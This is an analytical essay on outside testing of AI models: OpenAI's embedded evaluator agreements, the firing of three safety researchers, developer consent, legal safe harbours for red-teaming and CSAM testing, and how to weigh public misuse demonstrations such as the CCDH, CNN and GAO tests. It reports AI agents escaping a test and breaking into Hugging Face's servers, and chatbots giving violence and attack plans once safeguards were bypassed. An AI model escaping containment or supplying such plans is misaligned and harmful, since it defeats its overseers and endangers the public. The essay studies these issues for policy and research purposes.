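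OpenAI announced its own agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". The agreements provide less than that, and they vary:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against the company and whether it would notice.
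- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than METR had proposed.
- Transluce, a research lab, will spend about six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. As ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes, its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

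Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can also request delays to publication. Even a short delay could matter if it kept a finding back until after a launch.

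Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the objection rests on terms that the company and the assessors published themselves. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz also thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's promise, but he considers them useful and the four organisations well chosen. He notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety commitments. Deep access and full freedom to publish therefore do not guarantee that an assessor will examine the question that matters most to outsiders.

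### The OpenAI dismissals

A company can permit an evaluator to investigate without making clear what each employee may tell the evaluator. OpenAI confirmed on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the week before. The dispute concerns the researchers' contact with outside safety organisations, particularly METR.

OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said he was told, only verbally, that he was fired for "the way I communicated with METR". Nobody specified what he had said or when, and he pointed out that talking to METR was his job.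 He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. He took this to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that, according to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

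OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company says a thorough investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It describes a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter covered, and denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. In an earlier statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it says the three mishandled information "outside established company procedures". OpenAI did not publish the details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

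Parts of both accounts could be true. Someone whose job is to talk to METR can still tell METR something that the company has not cleared for release, and a company can use a real but minor breach as an excuse to remove critics. Outsiders cannot tell which happened here, because what the researchers shared and which rule they broke are not public. Wang warned that staff would conclude that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next, and this could happen whichever account is right. Employees who are unsure what they may share have good reason to say less, and the evaluator then learns less, whatever its contract allows.

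The November agreements set the limit more clearly. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that OpenAI approves in advance which employees may talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the assessors, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Assessors can ask to speak to more people. Employees on the approved list now have much less reason to fear being accused later of talking to the wrong organisation, but those who are not on it can't report a problem to Apollo without the company finding out. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that such interviews matter because staff can point out what evaluators have missed. All three dismissed researchers regard the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

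### The argument from the owner's consent

People sometimes defend an authorised test by saying that the owner agreed to it. Set out in full, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer owns the model.
2. An owner may permit other people to do things to its property that they would otherwise have no right to do.
3. The developer permitted this test, and the tester kept to the terms.
4. The test therefore wronged nobody.
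5. A test that wrongs nobody is ethical.

The claims about ownership are mostly sound for a commercial model that runs on the developer's own computers. It can be harder to establish whether the developer permitted a particular act, as the OpenAI dismissals show, but a well-written agreement can settle that too.

A developer's permission does not show that nobody was wronged, because it waives only the developer's own complaint. Anthropic cannot object that a bounty hunter broke its usage rules or embarrassed it by beating its classifiers, because it invited the attempt. But it cannot consent on behalf of people whom a leaked weapon recipe might injure, just as the owner of a chemical plant who invites engineers to test a valve to breaking point cannot consent for the people who live downwind. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that tests by two of its outside partners had let models act beyond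 the intended boundaries. OpenAI's consent could not cover whatever lay outside those boundaries.

A developer's permission also doesn't make a model's output less dangerous. This is clearest with models that anyone can download and run. Suppose a developer releases one under a licence that permits every use. If the developer's consent were enough to make a test ethical, every test of that model would be ethical, including one by a terrorist looking for instructions to make a weapon.

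Developers face lawsuits and bad publicity if a test goes wrong, so they often vet applicants, limit the scope and insist on secrecy. These conditions can protect outsiders as well, which is a good reason to expect an authorised test to be safer than an unauthorised one. But the protection comes from the conditions rather than the consent, since a developer could consent without imposing any of them, and an unauthorised tester could adopt some of them voluntarily.

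The last premise is also doubtful. If a tester stores a toxin recipe carelessly and, by luck, no one is hurt, most people would still call the test reckless.

Authorisation doesn't make an outside test independent, though readers often assume it does. It tends to reduce independence, because a developer that can refuse permission can also choose the tester, the question and the terms of publication. Money matters less than one might expect. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it uses free access and computing credit from the companies it assesses. Authorised findings can still be true, and several have embarrassed the companies that allowed the tests. But a reassuring result deserves more trust if the tester was free to publish an unfavourable one.

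## Authorisation by law

A test can break the developer's terms of use, laws against computer misuse, or laws against the harmful content itself. The developer can waive its own terms, and its permission usually settles the question of computer misuse. But its permission cannot excuse a crime under laws against content, which matter most for CSAM.

### What a developer can and cannot waive

An AI company's terms of use are a contract with each user. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that leading AI companies' terms prohibited outside research into most of the sensitive flaws in their models. A user who breaks the terms can lose their account and also face a lawsuit, unless the company has exempted that user, as it does bounty hunters and invited evaluators.

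The threat of losing an account may deter researchers even if no company ever sues. In a summary of their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, Longpre and seven colleagues pointed out that some researchers depend on the same accounts for other work. Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Longpre and colleagues also warned that researchers who can't predict a company's reaction have a reason to choose milder tests, such as testing text rather than more provocative images. If many do so, the terms steer independent research away from the worst failures.

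The main American law against computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people for accessing computers without permission. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans people from getting round the technical locks that protect copyrighted works, including software. Liability under both laws depends largely on whether the owner agreed, so a tester with the developer's permission has a strong defence against either charge.

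That answer works only for the developer's own systems. It would not cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face or a smaller intrusion by a model that can browse the web or send messages during a test.

Laws that ban certain content apply no matter who owns the model, but they cover only some of what testers look for. Getting a chatbot to write a phishing email and reading it is usually not a crime, but getting it to produce a sexual image of a child may be one as soon as the image exists. The developer's staff face the same risk as outsiders, and only the state can authorise a test for child sexual abuse material.

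### Good-faith testing without permission in the United States

Many testers have no testing agreement with the developer. An academic or journalist who tests a model through an ordinary account has probably broken the terms of use, and may also worry about the CFAA, under which companies can sue. This worry has some basis, since according to the Knight summary, OpenAI responded to the New York Times's copyright lawsuit by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

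In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Longpre and colleagues quote the department's definition, which requires the tester to access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, to work in a way designed to avoid harm to anyone, and to use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety.

The definition covers the tester's conduct as well as their motives. If a researcher finds a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons, reports it to the developer and later publishes a summary without the prompt, they would probably satisfy the part about avoiding harm. If they instead posted the working prompt on the day they found it, their intentions might be just as good, but it would be much harder to argue that they had designed the work to avoid harm.

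The policy gives fairly limited protection. It guides prosecutors but does not stop a company from suing, and the department can withdraw it at any time. It also concerns security flaws, while AI researchers often look for other failures. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says existing protections may not cover testing for discrimination, inaccuracy, toxic language and synthetic intimate images.

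It is not obvious where jailbreaks fit. A safety filter is a kind of security barrier, but someone who gets past it by prompting a chatbot has not broken into a computer in the ordinary sense. Longpre and colleagues extended the definition to include attempts to obtain any output that a company's usage policy normally forbids, but only for their own proposal, and prosecutors do not have to follow it. In 2024 the Justice Department was considering whether to give people who report flaws in AI systems protection under the CFAA.

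The Copyright Office considered the DMCA in the same year. It reviews exemptions to section 1201 every three years, and AI researchers had petitioned for one to cover research into the trustworthiness of AI. The Justice Department and some members of Congress wrote in support of legal protection. The Librarian of Congress, who oversees the office, refused the exemption, but largely because the office had concluded that section 1201 did not apply to the usual methods in the first place. It named three:

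- using jailbreak prompts to get past a model's filters
- opening a new account after the company has banned the old one
- evading limits on how quickly a user can send requests

The Hacking Policy Council had asked the office to adopt this reasoning, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which works with the council, welcomed it. If a company threatens a researcher with a section 1201 lawsuit, the researcher can now cite the office's view that the law does not cover jailbreak prompts. A court could still disagree. The decision also protects less than an exemption would have, because it concerns particular methods rather than research in general. For example, someone who breaks encryption to study a model for bias may still be liable.

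The decision also leaves other rules in place. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban does not violate section 1201, in the office's view, but probably breaches the company's terms and may still have to defend doing so under the CFAA. The next three-yearly review is due in 2027.

In 2025 a British minister said the government was considering changing the Computer Misuse Act to protect security researchers from prosecution if they met certain safeguards, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Security Minister*. The campaign, which had lobbied for such a defence for years, called this a breakthrough, but researchers cannot rely on a minister's announcement in court.

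### The safe harbour proposed in 2024

Longpre and colleagues, in a paper and an accompanying open letter, asked AI companies to provide the missing protection themselves through two voluntary promises. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue over good-faith research in the public interest. A technical safe harbour would commit it not to suspend or restrict researchers' accounts because of that research. Both would cover any flaw in the system, including every kind of output that the company's terms forbid.

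In return, researchers would have to obey the law, follow the company's policy for reporting flaws, protect users' privacy, and avoid harming users or disrupting the business.

Researchers need both promises, because a company that has agreed not to sue can still end a study by closing the account. Longpre and colleagues preferred not to let companies alone choose which researchers receive protected accounts. They suggested that companies could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide, or could at least give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes, while people without connections sometimes heard nothing back. This evidence came from informal conversations, so it shows what researchers believed better than it shows how OpenAI made its decisions.

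Under a safe harbour, the developer publishes conditions, and anyone who follows them has permission to test, including critics it would never have invited. Such testing can be more independent than most authorised tests because the developer does not pick the testers.

The developer still writes the reporting policy, however, and may still judge whether a researcher acted in good faith. According to the Knight summary, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" on that point in their protections for conventional security research. A researcher whose findings embarrass the developer might reasonably want somebody else to make that judgement.

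Some companies acted before the proposal was published. OpenAI read an early draft and extended its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its system if researchers reported flaws properly, but made no explicit legal promise. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a later policy brief, assessed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers.

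In January 2026, HackerOne, the platform behind Anthropic's open cyber programme, published standard terms that any of its customers can adopt. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that adopters promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, exempt researchers from some restrictive terms of service, and support them if a third party makes a claim over authorised research. The last promise partly covers harm to other companies' systems, which the developer cannot excuse in advance.

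With standard terms, researchers don't have to work out what each company means by "good faith research". HackerOne published such terms for ordinary software in 2022, and many organisations adopted them. But the later AI version protects researchers only if the developer adopts it, and only for systems that the developer owns or controls. It is also a commercial product for HackerOne's customers, so researchers cannot assume that it applies to every major model.

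The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, comes closer to the original proposal. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree not to take legal or technical retaliation, such as lawsuits or account suspensions, against independent outside evaluators for testing their most capable models and publishing the findings. In return, the evaluators must meet certain conditions, including following the developer's procedure for disclosing flaws responsibly.

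### Whether wrongdoers could use a safe harbour

One objection to the safe harbour is that anyone can claim to be a researcher. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon could send the same prompts as an academic studying the filter, then cite the safe harbour if the company noticed. A promise not to suspend accounts could also weaken account monitoring.

Longpre and his co-authors reply that the protection depends entirely on what the person did, which someone can check afterwards. A person who broke the law or ignored the reporting policy would lose it, and the company could act against them as it does now. They also argue that the present rules deter careful researchers, who obey terms of use, but not criminals, who ignore them. Attackers may therefore investigate weaknesses that nobody is examining on the public's behalf.

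This answer works well for lawsuits, which always come after the event, so the company loses nothing by waiting to see whether the tester behaved responsibly. It works less well for suspending accounts, because an attacker may get what they need if the company has to leave a suspicious account open until it can judge the user's motives.

The proposers accept that researchers are hard to tell from malicious users at this stage. They suggest that independent third parties could help, and that someone may need to review exemptions in advance. Advance review would address much of the objection, but it would also make the technical safe harbour more like an ordinary access programme, with an outside body instead of the company choosing the researchers. A hobbyist or a pseudonymous hacker such as Pliny the Liberator would probably struggle to qualify.

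Judging people afterwards also leaves honest researchers with some risk, because they may have to justify their actions in court and can't be certain that a judge will agree. Stricter conditions would keep out more impostors, but inexperienced researchers would be more likely to fall outside the protection by mistake.

The proposal does not try to protect research that is already illegal. This exclusion restricts research on most harmful content very little, but for CSAM it rules out the most direct test of whether a filter works, which is to ask the model for the material and see whether it complies.

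### The technology testing defence in Britain

The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that British law forbids creating, possessing or distributing sexual images of children, including images made with AI. According to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, this meant that developers and child-protection organisations could not test models directly, and most companies relied on "indirect and imperfect methods". The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) makes the slightly weaker claim that companies were either blocked from testing or faced significant legal risk. A developer that had repaired its filter therefore could not test the repair directly without legal risk.

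Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows a minister, the Secretary of State, to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against prosecution. Testers may investigate whether someone made or adapted a tool to produce illegal material, or whether a technology, such as a general-purpose image model, can be used to produce it.

The regulations can attach conditions to each authorisation and allow the minister to change, suspend or withdraw it. They can also require testers to pay fees and make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to breach the conditions. The Home Office wanted the power to create this offence in case an authorised tester seriously failed to follow the safety rules.

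Section 112 lists the offences for which the regulations can provide a defence. Besides those concerning CSAM, they include possessing extreme pornography and creating or sharing certain intimate images. The power in the original bill was narrower. Hanson, the Home Office minister, says in a letter to another peer, *L Hanson to L Davies of Gower*, that the government extended it to these harms and to advice on grooming children. The listed offences all concern sexual, indecent or obscene material, so the defence would not help someone testing whether a model gives advice on weapons or terrorism.

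Section 112 does not list the Computer Misuse Act, and nothing in section 111 overrides a company's terms of use. If a minister authorises a charity to test a chatbot that runs on a company's servers, the charity may have a defence for the images the chatbot produces, but the company could still close the charity's account for requesting them. A tester may therefore need the minister's permission for the content and the developer's permission for access. For a model that anyone can download, the minister's permission could matter much more than the developer's.

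Parliament has to approve the regulations, but it does not vote on who may test or on the conditions a minister sets for each tester. The Home Office compares authorising a tester to a contractual or regulatory process. It argues that the list of testers may change, and that delays in authorising new ones could leave gaps that put children at risk. This is a sensible reason for speed, but the arrangement leaves ministers a good deal of discretion. Section 111 does not require them to publish the testers' names, so the public may depend on the regulations or the government's goodwill to learn who they are.

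The UK government expects to authorise only a small number of organisations. Its press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says these could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks abuse images online. AISI and the Home Office planned to consult industry, police, academics and child-safety organisations about the conditions, which would be meant to prevent leaks of sensitive material, limit the tests and protect testers' wellbeing.

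Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only give ministers the power to create the defence by regulations. Ministers appear to have made none by August 2026. Until they do, a developer or charity that tests directly for CSAM cannot rely on section 111, however careful it is.

The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool designed or adapted to generate CSAM. Section 72, which contains the offence for England and Wales, had not come into force by August either. It includes defences for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime, for the intelligence services and for the communications regulator, Ofcom. These defences apply to charges about the tool, but not to charges about the images it produces. Someone who runs such a tool to examine it may therefore need protection from both kinds of charge, and section 112 allows ministers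 to provide it.

The defence would permit developers to test but would not require them to. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners thought the government should do more. AISI warns that checks before release cannot fully prevent misuse, especially of models that offenders can download and run on their own computers. Authorised testing is likely to be most useful for models that stay under the developer's control, because the developer can repair the filter that failed.

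### The missing safe harbour in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal protection. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) explains that AI-generated CSAM is generally illegal there, and that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children was the only group the federal government had authorised to handle CSAM.

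Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn argued in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024) that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated child sexual abuse material as speech, but not faked pornographic images of teenage girls. A tester can't know before the model responds whether the output will be lawful, and a mistake could lead to a serious criminal charge.

The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* found that legal risk was hindering mainstream AI companies' attempts to test their models for CSAM. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, a nonprofit that develops child-protection technology, told Mithani that Thorn would do more of this testing if it knew which parts were legally risky. For its own models, Thorn has to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store and review the material, which slows its work.

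Several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, nevertheless agreed in 2024 to follow principles drawn up by Thorn that include red-teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Few describe their testing publicly, possibly because they fear the legal consequences. Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts test for child sexual exploitation material, but it did not explain how.

Removing certain images from a model's training data may not prevent the problem. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, described early results from a harmless version of the experiment. Her team filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept, such as images of children, but the model could still combine that concept with another to produce a picture of a child wearing glasses. If models can also combine other concepts after such filtering, a developer can't assume that filtering has made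 its model safe. The harmless experiment can suggest a risk but can't show whether a particular filter would block an actual request for CSAM.

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow law that lets AI companies test for this material without fear of prosecution. She argues that offenders try everything they can think of to get past a filter, while the people responsible for the filter must limit their testing. Offenders are therefore likely to find some of the gaps first, and a law meant to protect children makes it harder for companies to close them.

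She repeated the call in January 2026, after many users of X had asked xAI's chatbot Grok to undress real women and children in photographs and it had often complied. According to the abstract of Pfefferkorn (2026), *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*, regulators worldwide were investigating, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. Newser quotes her as saying that the Justice Department's 2022 policy protected good-faith security researchers only after major hacks by Russian adversaries. She did not want Congress to wait as long to protect people who test AI models.

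Pfefferkorn considers other options weaker because only a law would protect every developer even after a change of government. The Justice Department could publish a letter promising not to prosecute red-teaming, or the president could issue an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw either. Companies could also make private agreements with the department, but each would need to negotiate its own.

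Her proposal faces the same objection as the general safe harbour, that offenders could pose as safety staff to generate abuse images. She suggests limiting the immunity to people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. This is easier to check than good faith, because the job or contract exists before the test begins. The case for checking in advance is also stronger with CSAM, since making the image may itself be the crime and no later investigation can undo it.

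But the limit would protect only testers the developer had chosen. An independent researcher or journalist who suspected that a company was neglecting the problem would still risk prosecution for checking. The British approach can in principle avoid this, because a minister can authorise a charity that has no contract with the developer. The government then chooses the testers, which may be an improvement if the developer is under suspicion.

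Pfefferkorn has also met political resistance from people who think a safe harbour would help large technology companies when Congress ought to punish them. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a commentary on her January article, agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI is much interested in making its model safer. The case for a safe harbour still holds, because other companies may want to test and be unable to. But the doubt about xAI suggests that Congress would need separate rules for a company that could test lawfully and chose not to.

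Some states have made their own exceptions. In April 2025, the governor of Arkansas signed a law banning the possession of computer-generated sexual images that are indistinguishable from those of a real child. The law exempts good-faith AI safety evaluations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to expand criminal offences related to child sexual abuse*. The Arkansas Legislature's *HB1877* (2025) defines adversarial testing as work done "in a controlled environment" and in collaboration with an AI developer. The developer's cooperation therefore helps make the test lawful, but only because the legislature made it a condition. The exception does not change federal law, so a contractor who followed the Arkansas rules exactly could still face a federal charge.

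OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that states protect good-faith efforts to detect and report CSAM and to red-team models for it, without shielding negligent or reckless conduct. It also calls for clear federal protection for red-teaming that involves images. OpenAI would benefit from these changes, but its request is consistent with what Thorn and the Stanford researchers have reported.

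The same document recommends that states make it a crime to attempt to create CSAM by prompting a model, even if the filter blocks the request. This would let prosecutors act against offenders before they succeed. It would also make the safe harbour more important, because testers deliberately send the same kinds of prompts as offenders. If a state criminalised attempts without adopting the safe harbour, testers might have to defend themselves in court even when the filter had worked.

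## Public misuse demonstrations as evidence

Most people who publish misuse demonstrations do not have permission from the developer or the state. They open ordinary accounts, ask for content that the filters should block, and report what they got. Nobody vets the work beforehand, so readers must judge it from what the tester chooses to show them.

### Who publishes demonstrations, and why

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online harms, wants to warn parents and persuade lawmakers to regulate AI companies. In its report *Fake Friend* (2025), it makes demands of OpenAI and policymakers and invites readers to donate. Journalists also warn the public, and sometimes work with campaigners, as CNN did with CCDH. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested four chatbots because a senator asked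 it to. Hackers such as Pliny the Liberator can gain status among their peers, and a security firm can advertise its services by showing that it can break a filter.

A tester's motive is a reason to look closely at how they chose the prompts, scored the answers and picked the examples. A campaigner may prefer a broad definition of harm, and a security firm may prefer one that makes the results look alarming. A developer that disputes the result also has a motive. But if a recording shows that a chatbot gave a certain answer, it gave that answer whatever the tester's motive.

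An evaluator's funding doesn't always predict its verdict either. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the family-advice nonprofit Common Sense Media, takes money from the makers of some products it evaluates, but its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated OpenAI's product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

### Three simulated teenagers

For *Fake Friend*, published in August 2025, CCDH's researchers invented three American 13-year-olds. One was depressed and had suicidal thoughts, one was fixated on losing weight, and one was curious about alcohol and drugs. The researchers registered a free ChatGPT account and wrote 20 prompts for each, then recorded conversations of up to two hours with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the chatbot refused, a simple pretext often changed its answer.

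The researchers then sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets software use the model directly. They labelled the 1,200 responses by hand. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. A response counted as harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour, even if it contained a warning. By that standard, 638 responses (53%) were harmful.

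CCDH also reports that only 36 of the 60 prompts produced a harmful response through the API. Of the 720 responses to those 36 prompts, 638 (about 89%) were harmful, while the other 24 prompts produced no harmful responses in 20 attempts each. The model therefore behaved fairly consistently from one attempt to the next, and a few chance successes can't explain CCDH's total.

The 53% figure covers answers to prompts that CCDH chose because they were risky, so it does not measure how often teenagers in general get harmful answers. The prompts also ranged widely in seriousness, from questions about suicide methods to one about foods that relieve stress. Only one prompt mentioned a specific age, and requests through the API do not carry the age registered on a ChatGPT account.

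The recorded conversations are better evidence than the API responses of how ChatGPT treated a user registered as 13. In these conversations, 45 of the 60 prompts led to harmful answers. CCDH suspects that hidden instructions in the app made the model more compliant than it was through the API. Some of the difference may also be because CCDH's researchers persisted after a refusal.

The Associated Press says it checked part of the work by reviewing more than three hours of the conversations. In a story carried by PBS, it reported that ChatGPT typically warned the user but then gave detailed, personalised plans. OpenAI replied that it was still refining the chatbot.

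### Ten chatbots and eighteen planned attacks

In November and December 2025, CCDH and CNN tested whether chatbots would help a teenager plan violence. *ChatGPT, Meta AI, and Gemini help plan violence, report says* (2026) describes the personas as two 13-year-old boys, one in Virginia and one in Dublin. The tests covered 18 scenarios, nine in each country, including school shootings, assassinations and bombings, according to The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel*.

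Each conversation had four questions. Punto Informatico's *I chatbot AI forniscono consigli su sparatorie e omicidi* explains that the first two suggested mental distress and an interest in violent crime, and the last two asked about a target and weapons. The researchers analysed 720 responses from ten chatbots. ASIS International reports that eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses, including Perplexity in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than they helped, and only Claude consistently discouraged the user, in 76% of responses.

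Putting the same questions to ten products allows their responses to be compared. If every chatbot had helped, the companies could have argued that no filter can recognise such conversations, but Claude's refusals make that argument hard to defend. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the testers registered as 18 on Claude, DeepSeek, Character.AI and Replika, so the results for those four don't show how they treat a user registered as a child.

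Gizmodo called the findings eyebrow-raising but limited in scope and statistical rigour. The study's design partly supports this criticism. Ten chatbots, 18 scenarios and four questions account for all 720 responses, so each chatbot seems to have gone through each scenario only once. The variety of scenarios makes it unlikely that one odd prompt produced the overall pattern, but a single run can't show how often a particular answer would recur.

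Meta said it "took immediate steps to fix the issue identified", according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Microsoft also reported improvements. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the test.

### The government's covert test

GAO tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling their developers, and released its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, on 18 November. Investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and two to an attack on the electricity grid. The report says that investigators triggered safeguards in all four chatbots, including refusals and account suspensions, but got past them with common bypass techniques. Each chatbot supplied information for an attack plan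 in less than 12 hours.

GAO checked the chatbots' plans through research, surveillance of the sites and interviews with experts. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that experts confirmed the explosives would detonate and the grid attack would have an effect. GAO withheld its prompts, the instructions it obtained and which chatbot produced each plan.

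The developers raised several objections, and GAO accepted some of them. It agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between the chatbots, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

### What a demonstration has to establish

To show that a filter failed, a tester has to establish that the output came from the model and version they name. Screenshots alone, such as those Pliny posted of Claude Fable 5, are weak evidence because anyone can edit them or crop out earlier messages. CCDH's recordings, which a news agency reviewed, are much stronger evidence.

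GAO's investigators based their plans on the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the rest, and GAO referred the company to its account of its methods. The distinction matters because an investigator with relevant training might turn vague answers into a workable plan that a beginner could not have produced.

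The version tested matters because developers often change their models and filters, sometimes under the same product name. All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the spring. Even if that is true, the finding still applies to the earlier versions, which people were using at the time.

A test meant to show that ordinary users are at risk has to resemble ordinary use. Using free accounts on default settings helps, but filters can vary with the account. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, told GAO that it treats paid American accounts like the ones GAO used as lower risk than free or foreign ones. The Youth AI Safety Institute had a related problem when it tested the alerts that ChatGPT is supposed to send to parents. More than a dozen new accounts produced no alerts, even when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, while accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations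 produced some.

A tester who uses only new accounts could underestimate the protection that established users get. OpenAI suggested in a statement to Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026) that most of the institute's testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. If so, the missing alerts would be weaker evidence about the finished system, though a parent who has just linked an account might reasonably expect the controls to work.

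OpenAI has also objected that CCDH's method doesn't reflect normal use. This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents 53% as the danger in a typical conversation. It has less force against the claim that the filters fail children in crisis, because the filters are meant to catch those rare conversations.

When a demonstration concerns weapons or attacks, the chatbot's answer also has to be accurate, because a bomb recipe that doesn't work is poor evidence of danger. GAO's experts checked the plans for accuracy, and the agency judged them "largely viable". But IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that one proposed date did not match any scheduled event and that other answers contained inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. An answer to a teenager in distress can be dangerous without being accurate. A farewell letter contains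 no facts to check but may still push a child towards suicide, and wrong advice about drug doses can be more dangerous than correct advice.

Uplift is the hardest condition to meet. GAO says the information it obtained "wasn't new", but that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. Anthropic pointed out that GAO had no baseline for what its investigators could have done without a chatbot. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope. GAO therefore estimated the weeks or months rather than measuring them.

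A proper comparison would give two similar groups the same task and amount of time, one with a chatbot and a search engine and the other with only the search engine. Experts would score the plans without knowing which group wrote them. This costs much more than collecting screenshots, and few campaign groups or newspapers could do it for every harm they investigate. They can still report that a filter failed, as long as they don't present the failure as proof of uplift.

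### Two failure rates behind the same screenshot

Suppose a tester sends the same forbidden request 200 times to each of two chatbots. Chatbot A gives a harmful answer once, and chatbot B gives one 150 times. If the tester posts a screenshot of one harmful answer from each, readers can't tell from the screenshots which chatbot fails more often.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers in 200 attempts | 1 | 150 |
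| Observed rate | 0.5% | 75% |
| Plausible range for the true rate (95% confidence) | 0.01% to 2.8% | 68% to 81% |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in ten attempts, at the observed rate | 5% | Over 99.9% |
| Harmful answers if 10,000 people ask once, at the observed rate | 50 | 7,500 |

A child who asks chatbot A once will almost certainly get a refusal, but would probably get a harmful answer from chatbot B. The difference may matter less to a determined attacker, who could get a harmful answer from chatbot A by repeating the request about 200 times on average. Software could do this quickly if account monitoring did not block it.

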